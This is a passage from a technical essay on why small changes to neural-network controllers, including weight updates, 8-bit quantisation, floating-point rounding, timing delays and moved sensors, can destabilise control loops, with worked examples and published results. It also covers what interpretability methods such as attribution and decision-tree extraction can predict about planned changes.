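By the end of training, the learning rate had fallen to zero and the standard network matched the expert, even without averaging. The swings therefore matter most to an engineer who stops training early or keeps adjusting a controller after deployment. They were also far milder for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid, although the humanoid is the more complicated machine.

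The experiment strongly supports the sensitivity claim. It supports the opacity claim less strongly because, although nobody could tell from the one-step error which update would produce good walking, running any one of them in the simulator showed whether it did.

### When growth outpaces discounting

In a real loop, L changes from state to state, so researchers use an average growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. Over t steps, a very small gap between two runs grows roughly like exp(λt). A loop that always multiplies gaps by 1.1 has λ = log 1.1, or about 0.095. If λ is negative, gaps shrink.

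Discounting works against this growth. After t steps the gap has grown by exp(λt) but counts for only γ^t, so its contribution to the return changes like exp((λ + log γ)t). Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out the consequences for a policy without randomness in a plant whose states stay within limits. If λ is below -log γ, discounting wins, and a small enough change in the starting state alters the return at most in proportion. If λ is above -log γ, the best general guarantee is weaker. For policies with weights θ and θ' that lie close together and total costs J(θ) and J(θ'), it is

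|J(θ) - J(θ')| ≤ C|θ - θ'|^α, with α = -log γ / λ,

where C is some constant. The number α is the Hölder exponent. When α is 1, a change a tenth as large has a limit a tenth as large. The smaller α gets, the less an engineer gains by making the change smaller.

A version of one of their examples has a single number for its state:

s(t+1) = 1.1s(t) + b, but never more than 1.

The state starts at 0, each step has a cost of |s|, and the discount factor is 0.99. If b = 0, the state never moves and the total discounted cost is 0. If b is one millionth, the state reaches its cap of 1 at step 121 and stays there, and the total is about 33. A run that started at the cap and stayed there would have a total of 100.

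Making b even smaller helps little. When b is one billionth, a thousandth of its previous value, the total cost is still about 16. The Hölder exponent α here is 0.01005/0.0953, or about 0.105, so halving the cost takes a change roughly 700 times smaller.

Discounting can also hide a failure. Changing 1.1 to 1.005 lowers λ to about 0.005, below the threshold of 0.01005. With b at one millionth, the total cost is only about 0.02. The state still ends up at its cap after about 1,700 steps, which an operator would certainly notice, but by then each step is discounted so heavily that the failure barely affects the score.

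The theorem describes the worst case. If the cost function is constant, the return is smooth however far the states diverge, so a large exponent means only that the return may be irregular.

### Smooth on paper, steep in practice

Wang and colleagues add an important caveat. If a run has a fixed number of steps and the plant responds smoothly, the return is a smooth function of the weights, with a definite slope at every point. But that slope can be enormous. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, bound how steeply the return over T steps can change with the starting state:

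slope ≤ K((γL)^T - 1)/(γL - 1),

where K is how fast the reward changes with the state. This has the same form as the growth bound, with γL in place of L. In the example with factor 1.1, γL is 1.089 and K is 1, so the limit is about 57,000 for 100 steps and about 290 million for 200. An engineer who can set a number to only six decimal places could not tell such a slope from a jump.

The same caveat applies to the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who calculated returns over 1,000 steps. They made small changes to the weights of small networks and plotted the results for three simulated machines. For an inverted pendulum, the plot was nearly a straight line. For the acrobot, a two-part arm that swings chaotically, they estimated a Hölder exponent of about 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For a one-legged hopper, the plot was almost straight at γ = 0.8, rougher at 0.9 and completely jagged at 0.99. The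 networks had random weights rather than trained ones, so the results are better evidence about the machines than about the controllers engineers would install.

### Chaos in trained policies

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Young and Pugeault trained policies with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks. To measure Lyapunov exponents, they then shifted the starting state very slightly and tracked the gap between the original and shifted runs. With no control, the exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3, another common algorithm, produced negative exponents on the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Dreamer V3, which trains its policy in a learned model of the plant, produced mildly positive ones.

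On the walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos: runs that started close together separated exponentially while staying within a bounded region. In one case, tilting a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start put it on a clearly different course after about 50 steps.

Those experiments changed the state rather than the weights. The growth bound connects the two because a changed action at one step changes the state at the next.

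A chaotic policy can still perform well. Dreamer V3 averaged about 949 points out of 1,000 on the walking task, with an exponent of 0.161. Two runs can put the left foot down at different moments and both walk well. However, Young and Pugeault also found that rewards diverged on the harder tasks, and that a tiny shift at the start could greatly reduce the total reward for a walker that did well on average.

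Researchers tried to reduce the chaos by having Dreamer V3 imagine several futures from the same state and penalising the policy when those futures spread apart. For a walker that only had to stand, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, which means a gap takes about 141 steps to grow 10,000-fold instead of about 55. For the walking task, the exponent fell only from 0.161 to 0.141, which delays the same growth by about eight steps. On one of the seven tasks, swinging up a pole, the exponent rose. The penalty can slow the growth of gaps, but the loop usually remains chaotic.

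Chaos limits prediction even when nothing about the controller is opaque. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the policy just multiplies the state by a number θ, and the closed loop is

s(t+1) = θs(t)(1 - s(t)).

Over part of the plotted range of θ, very small changes in θ make the total cost fluctuate violently. Although anyone can read this controller, nobody can predict its states far into the future from a rounded measurement. Averages are easier to predict. Rudd-Jones and colleagues show that two runs of this same loop soon lose all resemblance, but the share of time spent near each value settles into a stable pattern. An engineer might therefore forecast a chaotic plant's average energy use fairly well without knowing what the plant will do at a particular time.

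### Which changes to the weights do harm

The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) tests this on a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. Random changes to the weights reduced the robot's return by more than half, while carefully chosen changes that altered its actions by the same amount left the return unchanged.

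Even after these harmless-looking changes, which left the average return the same, the new policy moved its legs in a different pattern and did badly from different starting positions. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether an update is safe just from how far the actions have moved.

Small changes to a policy's weights affect its return more in some regions of the weight space than in others. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that popular algorithms pass through "noisy neighborhoods", where a single training update can lead to a wide range of returns. They also found simple paths through the weight space from these neighborhoods to steadier policies, and developed a procedure to follow them. A finished controller's sensitivity therefore depends partly on where training happens to stop.

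More recent research tries to steer training toward calmer regions. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, had PPO predict the whole distribution of future returns rather than just the average, and discouraged it from entering states where that distribution had extreme tails. They then measured the standard deviation of the return after one further update, averaged over ten seeds:

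| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the tail penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |

The penalty cut the spread by about three quarters for the walker and the hopper but made HalfCheetah less stable. Predicting the distribution without penalising its tails raised the walker's spread to 1,246. Jabs and colleagues suggest that ordinary PPO does well on HalfCheetah because its forecasts of the return already track the real variation there. This explanation is plausible, but four robots are too few to establish it as a rule.

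Another approach is to train on disturbed weights from the start. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and moves the original toward the copies that scored best. It therefore favours weights that still work when shifted slightly. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) measured how much disturbance a policy can take by changing each layer's weights in random directions by a fraction of the overall size of those weights. They recorded the fraction at which half of the altered policies no longer solved the task.

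Policies from evolution strategies tolerated larger changes than PPO's in every setting tested. Nisioti and colleagues found that PPO's policies were just as fragile to changes along the gradients PPO follows in training as to random changes. Evolution strategies need more trial runs, however, and did worse than PPO on HalfCheetah, where good policies seem to need finely tuned weights. The robustness measure is also based on half of all random changes, so a few small changes could still do serious harm.

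Training language-model agents to tolerate changes to their weights can also help. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) reports policies that generally withstood such changes better than the alternatives. Every method failed when the changes became extreme. On a simulated shopping task, storing each weight in four bits cut success to below 10 percent.

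Measuring the effect of a weight change requires knowing how much outcomes vary when the weights stay the same. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), changing one number that affects a robot's gripper altered the result of 24 out of 64 stacking attempts, turning 12 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. Repeating runs with unchanged weights and the same seeds altered between 28 and 58 percent of outcomes, so the 24 altered results are not good evidence that the robot is extraordinarily sensitive to that number. One suspected cause of the variation between repeated runs is tiny differences in the graphics processor's calculations, which the robot's motion amplifies.

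The single-number change had no detectable effect on stacking, but changing a threshold applied while the robot runs raised successes from 23 to 36 out of 64, a difference that chance would rarely produce. An engineer who doesn't run the unchanged policy repeatedly could easily blame an update for differences that would have appeared anyway.

### A stable plant can still mislead its controller

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that amplification can happen even in stable plants. In the cases they construct, disturbances die out exponentially, both when nobody controls the plant and when the expert does. An imitator with smooth responses and no randomness can still make errors in use that exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

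Recordings of a good expert may not show how the plant responds to correction. Suppose one plant follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) and its expert uses u = -0.5x. A second plant follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) - u(t), and its expert uses u = 0.5x. Each expert reduces the factor that multiplies x at each step from 0.9 to 0.4. An imitator that applies the wrong expert's rule raises it to 1.4, so small deviations grow by 40% at each step.

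Doing nothing would be safe in both plants, with a factor of 0.9. The proof uses more elaborate plants in which the recordings rule out doing nothing, because the imitator has to act to match the expert. It still cannot tell which plant it has. In simulations of such a plant, taking no action eventually did better than every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identify several ways to avoid exponential error growth. The policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, so that the plant's own stability can damp errors before the policy reacts to them. It can also help if the policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, or if the expert demonstrates from a wide range of states. If the plant itself may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. These results apply to learners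 that don't know the plant's equations, and an engineer with an accurate model is in a much better position.

A controller can also push a stable loop into states where it stops being stable. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) examines this for a network that learns from recordings made while a conventional controller runs the plant alone. Once the network starts acting, it changes which states occur, and the recordings no longer represent them. Lippi proves that this shift stays bounded as long as the loop remains stable. With a single state variable, the bound is e/(1 - L), the value the growth bound approaches over many steps when L is below 1.

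The simulations show how that condition can fail. They use a joint that follows

x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.15x(t)³ + u(t) + noise,

with a conventional controller that pushes back by 0.6 for each unit of error and also damps the motion. Ignoring the damping, the loop multiplies small gaps by 0.45 + 0.45x². At 0.3 radians, the size of the swings in the training recordings, this is about 0.49. At 1.2 radians it is about 1.1. When Lippi asked for larger swings and kept the network's weights fixed, the joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

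Letting the network keep learning in small steps reduced the tracking error to 0.0044, compared with 0.122 for the fixed network in the 36 runs where it did not diverge. Learning too fast raised the error to 19.3, so the learning rate is another sensitive setting. Lippi attributes the divergence to the network changing the states it then receives as input. But the test also required larger swings than the training recordings contained, and the simulations do not show how often a fixed network would have failed if the task had stayed the same.

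### Loops that shrink differences

When L is below 1, the gap between two policies cannot exceed e/(1 - L), however long they run. This limit is 2e at L = 0.5 and 100e at L = 0.99, so the gap can grow much larger in a barely stable loop than in a strongly stable one.

Suppose the reactor's engineers use k = 1, which gives a factor of 0.2. They then replace the rule with a neural network whose action never differs from the rule's by more than 0.1 degrees. If a reactor controlled by the rule and one controlled by the network start at the same temperature, they will never be more than 0.125 degrees apart, even if nobody understands how the network works.

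Several of the experiments contain these milder loops. The policies that SAC and TD3 trained for simple tasks made nearby runs converge. Block and colleagues found almost no amplification of training noise in a simulated quadcopter, and none in simple linear systems on the border of stability.

The guarantee requires L only for the old loop, which engineers may have studied for years, so it is a useful starting point for updates with guaranteed stability. However, the limit on e must hold in every state the new policy might reach, including those that the old controller's recordings don't cover.

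## Changes to arithmetic, timing and sensors at deployment

A trained policy controls the plant using a chip, a clock and a set of sensors, and engineers can change any of these without retraining the policy. They may switch to a cheaper processor, share a data link with other equipment, or move a camera bracket that is in the way. Engineers don't intend such a change to alter the policy's behaviour, so the people who approve it may not think of it as a change to the controller.

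### Rounding a weight to eight bits

Training programs usually keep each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which holds about seven significant digits. Many small chips run faster and use less power with 8-bit integers. Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

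An 8-bit integer can take any value from -128 to 127. Suppose an engineer reserves four of the bits for fractions, so that the integer m stands for m/16. The chip can then represent numbers from -8 to about 7.94 in steps of 0.0625. A common scheme works like this:

1. The conversion program multiplies each weight by 16 and rounds to a whole number. A weight of 0.71 becomes 11.36 and then 11, which stands for 0.6875.
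2. For each unit, the chip multiplies the integer weights by the integer inputs and adds up the products in a wider register, so that nothing overflows.
3. The chip divides the sum by 16, drops the remainder and adds the unit's offset.
4. It applies the ReLU and cuts off large results at a fixed cap.

Each rounded weight is off by at most 1/32, which is enough to reverse a close decision. Take a controller that scores two actions by adding up two weighted inputs, both equal to 1:

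| Action | Weights | Score | Stored integers | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.71 and 0.34 | 1.05 | 11 and 5 | 1.00 |
| Hold speed | 0.66 and 0.35 | 1.01 | 11 and 6 | 1.06 |

The full-precision controller brakes and the rounded one holds its speed, because both braking weights happened to round down and the other two up. Rounding two weights can shift a score by at most 1/16, so it can shift the difference between two scores by at most 1/8. Rounding therefore cannot change any choice that the full-precision controller makes by a wider margin.

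Real networks add up many more terms. With 64 inputs of size 1, rounding could shift a score by 2 in the worst case. If the rounding errors have random directions, they mostly cancel and would typically total about 0.14.

### What fewer bits did to a controller

Whether a shift of that size matters depends on the plant as well as the network. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, trained a 53-neuron network with reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart. They simulated 8-bit arithmetic during training, then converted the finished network to other formats. For each format, they measured the return and computed how far the converted network's action could differ from the 8-bit network's over a set of starting states.

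| Bits | Mean return | Largest difference from the 8-bit action |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 67.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Removing one bit reduced the controller's return by 93 percent. This is strong evidence of sensitivity, although it comes from one network on a textbook task. It is weaker evidence that the effects of small changes are hard to predict, because anyone with the simulator would have seen the failure on the first test run. Predicting the effect by analysis alone was harder. When Giacobbe and colleagues widened the set of states to cover those the cart passes through in use, the comparison between 8 and 10 bits had not finished after 24 hours.

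An extra bit can move behaviour further from the full-precision network's. It halves the largest possible rounding error, but the error in a particular number can grow. Suppose the reactor's deviation grows by 30 percent per step, so that k must exceed 0.3 to keep the loop stable, and an engineer picks k = 0.3125. Rounded to one, two and three fractional bits, k becomes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, so the loop is stable with one bit, unstable with two and stable again with three.

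The published version of the paper makes the same point about networks. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) constructed a small network that gives the right answer throughout a range of inputs when it has one or three fractional bits, but not when it has two. They also measured how often a specification that holds for a full-precision network still holds after quantisation. Their network had 890 neurons and read handwritten digits. The specification, called robustness, was that its answer must stay correct however the pixels change within a small limit. They obtained results in every format for 244 images:

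| Bits | Specification held only in full precision | Specification held only after quantisation | Images read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

Over the whole set, the mismatch shrinks as the number of bits rises, until only one image is left in each direction. Individual images don't follow this trend, and some met the specification with 7 bits but failed it with 9 and 10. At 6 bits, the network misread more than a quarter of the images, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed most of the damage.

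Accuracy tests do not always reveal the effects of changing the number format. In the same paper, a network that predicts students' maths scores had an average error between 4.1 and 4.6 percent in every format. But the largest possible gap between its predictions for two students who differ only in gender rose from 15 points with 10 bits to 22 points with 6 bits.

Rounding also affects the measurements. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example

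f = ReLU(2x₁ - 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

whose output must not fall below 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498 the exact output is 2.745. With six fractional bits it is about 2.69, which breaks the limit. All four weights are whole numbers, so the conversion leaves them intact, and the error comes from cutting the inputs down to about 0.734 and 0.484. If the chip rounded to the nearest value instead of always down, the inputs would become 0.75 and 0.5, the output would be 2.75, and the limit would hold. The choice of rounding rule is therefore a setting too, though few engineers would think to list it.

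One remedy is to verify the quantised network itself, but this is slow. Giacobbe and colleagues needed a median of 3 hours 41 minutes per image. Henzinger and colleagues then proved that, for a broad class of specifications, the problem is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists generally believe such problems to be harder than NP-complete ones, which include the usual full-precision version. Henzinger and colleagues nevertheless made verification much faster in practice. On a 6-bit digit-recognition network with 52,650 parameters, they cut the median time for the images that finished from about 47 minutes to 5 seconds. With the widest pixel changes they tried, their method settled 54 of 97 images, while the older method settled one.

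### Proofs that assume exact arithmetic

Even a network that keeps its 32-bit weights differs slightly from the model used to verify it. Most verification tools treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but a processor rounds after nearly every operation, and its result depends on the order of the additions. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls slightly between 15 and 15.000003.

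Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such discrepancies to find inputs that violated proved properties. They started with 64 images for which a tool called MIPVerify had proved a network robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched the range the proof covered for a nearby image that the running network classified differently. They repeated the search with five standard software routines for the same calculation and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases.

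The number of violations depended heavily on the routine. Winograd convolution, a fast method for graphics processors, violated the proof in 32 of its 64 cases, while plain matrix multiplication on the same processor did so in 8. A software update that only selects a faster routine can therefore invalidate a proof, even though the weights stay the same.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the very edge of what the tool could prove, but most images are far from that edge. Murray (2026) studied a more cautious method in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The method computes how fast the winning score's lead could shrink as the image changes, and certifies the image only if the lead would survive the permitted change. Murray searched for violations of these certificates in three ordinarily trained image networks and found none at the usual sizes of pixel change.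 Violations appeared only when the permitted change was around a millionth or less.

Murray could produce violations at normal sizes by sabotaging the weights, adding a million to every unit in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. With exact numbers, the two steps cancel almost perfectly. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.03 added to a million disappears. The sabotaged digit-reading network lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, yet 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a network that classifies photographs, 370 certificates (7.9 percent) were false.

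Floating-point rounding is therefore a serious worry for an operator who accepts weights from an untrusted supplier, and a much smaller one for an operator who trains the network in-house. But these experiments test single outputs, and a controller's errors can accumulate. If a control loop multiplies the existing error by 1.1 at each step and each step adds a new error of one ten-millionth, the total error can reach 1 in about 145 steps.

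Some tools account for rounding in the running network. Murray lists ERAN, FMIPVerify and QNNVerifier, and adds a new certifier. Several of the best-known tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV, assume exact arithmetic.

Accounting for rounding makes certification harder. On five image networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the tightest version of Murray's certifier could still certify 77 to 99.9 percent of the correctly classified images that it could certify with exact arithmetic. ERAN could still certify 99.6 percent on one network but only 1 to 70 percent on the other four, even though Murray favoured ERAN by undercounting its rounding errors. Neither tool could certify any images in 16-bit arithmetic.

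Another approach is to check the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose program checkers 912 such tasks, some as small as a single function. On average, the checkers gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the tasks and a wrong one on 3 percent.

### One step of delay

A slower chip, a busier data link or an extra filter can make a measurement out of date by the time the controller acts on it. Suppose the reactor's controller sees the temperature one step late, so that u(t) = -kx(t-1). The loop becomes

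x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) - kx(t-1).

If each step multiplies the deviation by a number z, then z must satisfy z² - 1.2z + k = 0. When k exceeds 0.36, both solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the temperature oscillates, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k per step. The swings shrink only if k is below 1.

Without the delay, k = 1.1 is an excellent setting, since each step removes 90 percent of the deviation. With one step of delay, √k is about 1.05, and the swings grow roughly elevenfold in fifty steps. Longer delays narrow the range of safe settings further:

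| Delay in steps | Values of k that keep the loop stable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 | none |

How well a controller tolerates one kind of change is a poor guide to how well it tolerates another. With k = 0.25, just above the lower limit, a small cut in k would be dangerous, but the controller tolerates four steps of delay. With k = 1.1, near the middle of the original range, it does not tolerate even one.

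Running a controller less often has a similar effect. With k = 1.2 and no delay, the controller removes any deviation in a single step. Suppose it instead updates its action only every second step and holds that action in between. The first step still brings the deviation to zero, but the second applies the same push again, which makes the deviation -1.2 times its original value. This repeats every two steps, so the temperature swings more and more widely, even though the control rule is unchanged and each measurement is current when the controller reads it.

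The same problem could affect policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that committing to such sequences can stop errors from growing in a plant that is stable by itself. But the reactor is not stable by itself, and each action after the first in a sequence relies on an older measurement.

A neural network may respond steeply in some states and gently in others, so no single k describes it. For example, a policy might push back by 1.1 for each degree of deviation up to one degree, and by 0.5 for each degree beyond that. Without delay, this policy is stable everywhere. With one step of delay, small deviations grow and large ones shrink, so the temperature keeps swinging by more than a degree. A test for runaway temperatures alone would not detect these swings.

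Formal proofs usually assume a fixed control frequency. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that existing methods work poorly at high frequencies, and instead analyses a controller that acts continuously. In a case study of steering from camera images, the new method found a reasonable region of guaranteed safety. In real systems, small timing errors make the control frequency fluctuate, so neither assumption holds exactly. The paper leaves the effects of this fluctuation to future work. In the meantime, an engineer with a simulator can test how much delay the policy tolerates by feeding it old measurements. This takes little effort, but it only covers the delays and starting states tested.

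### Moving a sensor

Moving a sensor can have the same effect as changing the controller's settings. If engineers move the reactor's thermometer to a spot where it registers only 70 percent of each deviation, a controller with k = 0.25 behaves as if k were 0.175, and the reactor runs away. With k = 1, the effective value is 0.7, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

If the thermometer always reads 0.1 degrees too high, the loop stays stable but settles 0.5 degrees too low with k = 0.25 and 0.125 degrees too low with k = 1. Engineers who know the sensor's new scale and offset can correct for both in software before the reading reaches the policy.

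Cameras are harder to correct, because moving one changes nearly every pixel. If a camera one metre from a table turns by two degrees, the scene shifts by about 3.5 centimetres, which can be enough to make a gripper miss a cup. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the simulated test of robot models that also varied the wording of instructions, modest changes could cut success rates from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Moving the camera and altering the robot's starting pose were among the most harmful changes.

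Changes that an installer might make by accident had a large effect here, which is good evidence that these models are sensitive. They tended to disregard language, so a narrow test that varied only the instruction would have made them look misleadingly robust. However, a policy that reads three thermometers may react quite differently from one that reads images.

### Training over varied conditions

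If engineers know that cameras move and links slow down, they can include such changes in training through domain randomisation. The simulator picks a new delay, sensor position or friction value for each run, and the policy is trained to achieve a high return across all of them. This directly addresses the cause of many failures, which is that the policy was trained on only one version of the plant.

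Training for a known change can work very well. Giacobbe and colleagues simulated 6-bit arithmetic while training a second digit reader, which then scored 98.5 percent with 6 bits and 98.6 percent in full precision. Their first digit reader, trained without this step, had dropped from 94.7 to 77.4 percent. The two networks had different designs, so the training may not explain the whole difference. Training for one precision also does not always help at another. The cart controller, trained with 8-bit arithmetic, got a perfect score with 8 bits but still failed with 7.

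Training on many variations helps more broadly, but does not guarantee success on a new one. Developers had trained one robot model on reworded instructions, but Watts and Cui still found wordings that made it fail.

Designing a controller for varied conditions can also reduce its performance, by an amount that depends on what varies. If the reactor's thermometer might register anything from 70 to 130 percent of the true deviation, k = 1 still removes at least half the deviation at every step across the whole range. If a busy link might cause a delay of up to three steps, k has to stay below 0.37 to be safe, which slows the controller even when there is no delay. With k = 0.3 and no delay, about 35 percent of a deviation is left after ten steps, whereas k = 1 would have removed practically all of it.

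A policy with memory can avoid some of this cost. If the controller knows that its measurement is one step old and remembers its last action, it can work out the present temperature from

x(t) = 1.2x(t-1) + u(t-1)

and respond as if there were no delay. A network with memory could learn something similar from varied training, and could even learn to recognise the delay from how the plant responds. But it then depends on the figure of 1.2 being right, so it has swapped some sensitivity to delay for sensitivity to errors in the simulator.

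Engineers also have to test changes together, because two changes that are each safe alone can make the system unstable when combined. With k = 0.9, the reactor is stable with either one step of delay or a thermometer that registers 130 percent of the deviation. With both, the effective k is 1.17, above the limit of 1 for a one-step delay, and the swings grow by about 8 percent per step.

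## What interpretability can say about a planned change

Testing every combination of delay, number format and sensor position soon becomes impractical. With a usable description of the controller, an engineer could predict a change's effect before making it, as with the reactor's rule u = -kx. Interpretability researchers try to produce such descriptions for trained neural networks.

Much of this research explains actions that a network has already taken. Such an explanation can be correct without helping anyone plan a change. An engineer may know that a car braked because of a pedestrian and still not know whether it will brake after its controller's weights are reduced from 32 bits to 8. A harder test of an explanation is to use it to write down what the controller will do after the change, then make the change and check.

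*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for a similar standard. In its example, a translation model might choose grammatical gender by responding to gender directly or by relying on the person's profession. Both explanations fit the model's behaviour and are reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on unfamiliar data can settle which one to act on. Such predictions are still hard to make. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list predicting behaviour in new situations and understanding what arises during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) as unsolved problems.

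### Scoring the inputs

Attribution gives each input a score for its influence on an action. A common score is the slope, meaning how much the action changes per unit of change in that input while the others stay fixed. Suppose a reactor controller reads the temperature deviation x and a pressure p, and computes

u = -0.5x - 10 ReLU(p - 5).

At x = 1 and p = 4.9, the action is -0.5. Its slope is -0.5 with respect to temperature and 0 with respect to pressure, so pressure appears not to matter. If a technician then fits a new pressure sensor that reads 0.2 higher, the controller receives 5.1 and its action becomes -1.5, three times as strong.

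Another common score replaces an input with a neutral value, such as zero, and measures how much the action changes. Pressure again scores 0, because the ReLU is also off at p = 0. Both scores are correct, but neither includes the distance to the threshold, which is only 0.1. The same problem arises in any ReLU network, because the slopes describe the linear formula that applies at the current input but not where that formula stops applying.

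An engineer could find the threshold by trying pressures from 4.7 to 5.1. That works well for one sensor, but it tests the planned change rather than forecasting it. When a camera moves, thousands of pixels change together, and scores for single pixels are of little use.

For policies that take images as input, researchers often show attribution as a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influence the policy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They built a method for testing such explanations by changing the game. If a map suggests that an agent is following the ball, for example, moving the ball should change what the agent does. They applied the method to three types of map on Atari games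 and concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring a policy than for explaining it.

Attribution also works poorly when engineers retrain a controller. The slopes apply to only one set of weights, so engineers have to recompute them after retraining, and even the new slopes can miss the difference that matters. For example, the two earlier reactor controllers that differed only in k₂, the response below the target, have the same slope above the target, even though below it one recovers and the other runs away.

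*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compares anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag unusual records. One detector is trained once and runs unchanged on all later data. Four others, with the same settings, are each trained on data from one later period. Comparing their explanations separates the effect of retraining from the effect of changes in the data. The same design would work for controllers.

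### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A more ambitious approach is to replace the network with a policy people can read, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, like "Is the pole leaning right by more than two degrees?" Each answer leads to another question or an action.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER that extracts such a tree from a trained network. The network serves as a teacher. It supplies its chosen action in any state, along with Q(s, a), the return to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and the network decides everything afterwards. VIPER then repeats four steps:

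1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The first time, this is the network itself, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Label every recorded state with the network's action and add it to the pool.
3. Draw a training sample from the pool, favouring states where a bad action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

At the end, the program keeps the tree that did best in validation. The first step runs the tree because its small errors lead to states the network would never have visited, and the tree needs to learn what to do there. The third step selects states with probability proportional to the network's expected return minus the return after the worst action. If the worst action lowers the expected return by 0.1 on an open road and by 10 beside a cliff, a recorded cliff state is 100 times as likely to be sampled as a recorded road state. The tree can then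 be small, because it uses few questions for choices that hardly affect the return. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and actions together) for a perfect score, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
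| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible, so the trees lost no performance there. On Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner, the tree lost about 4 percent. A better method might have produced a smaller tree or one that lost less, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The Pong tree's task was easier than a camera-based controller's would be, because its inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image.

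A person can trace one action through a tree of 9,757 nodes, since the path may pass through little more than a dozen of its 4,878 questions. But changing a threshold near the top sends a whole region of states into other branches, and nobody can follow all of those by eye. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction about VIPER, noting that it is always possible to list the rules that led to an action, but that people cannot carry out a deep tree's calculations themselves.

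The 31-node tree for simplified Pong is small enough to print on a page, and it played perfectly in ordinary test games. Bastani and colleagues then gave the tree and the game's exact equations to a solver, a program that searches for any case that violates a formula. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network handled that case correctly, so extracting the tree from the network had introduced the fault.

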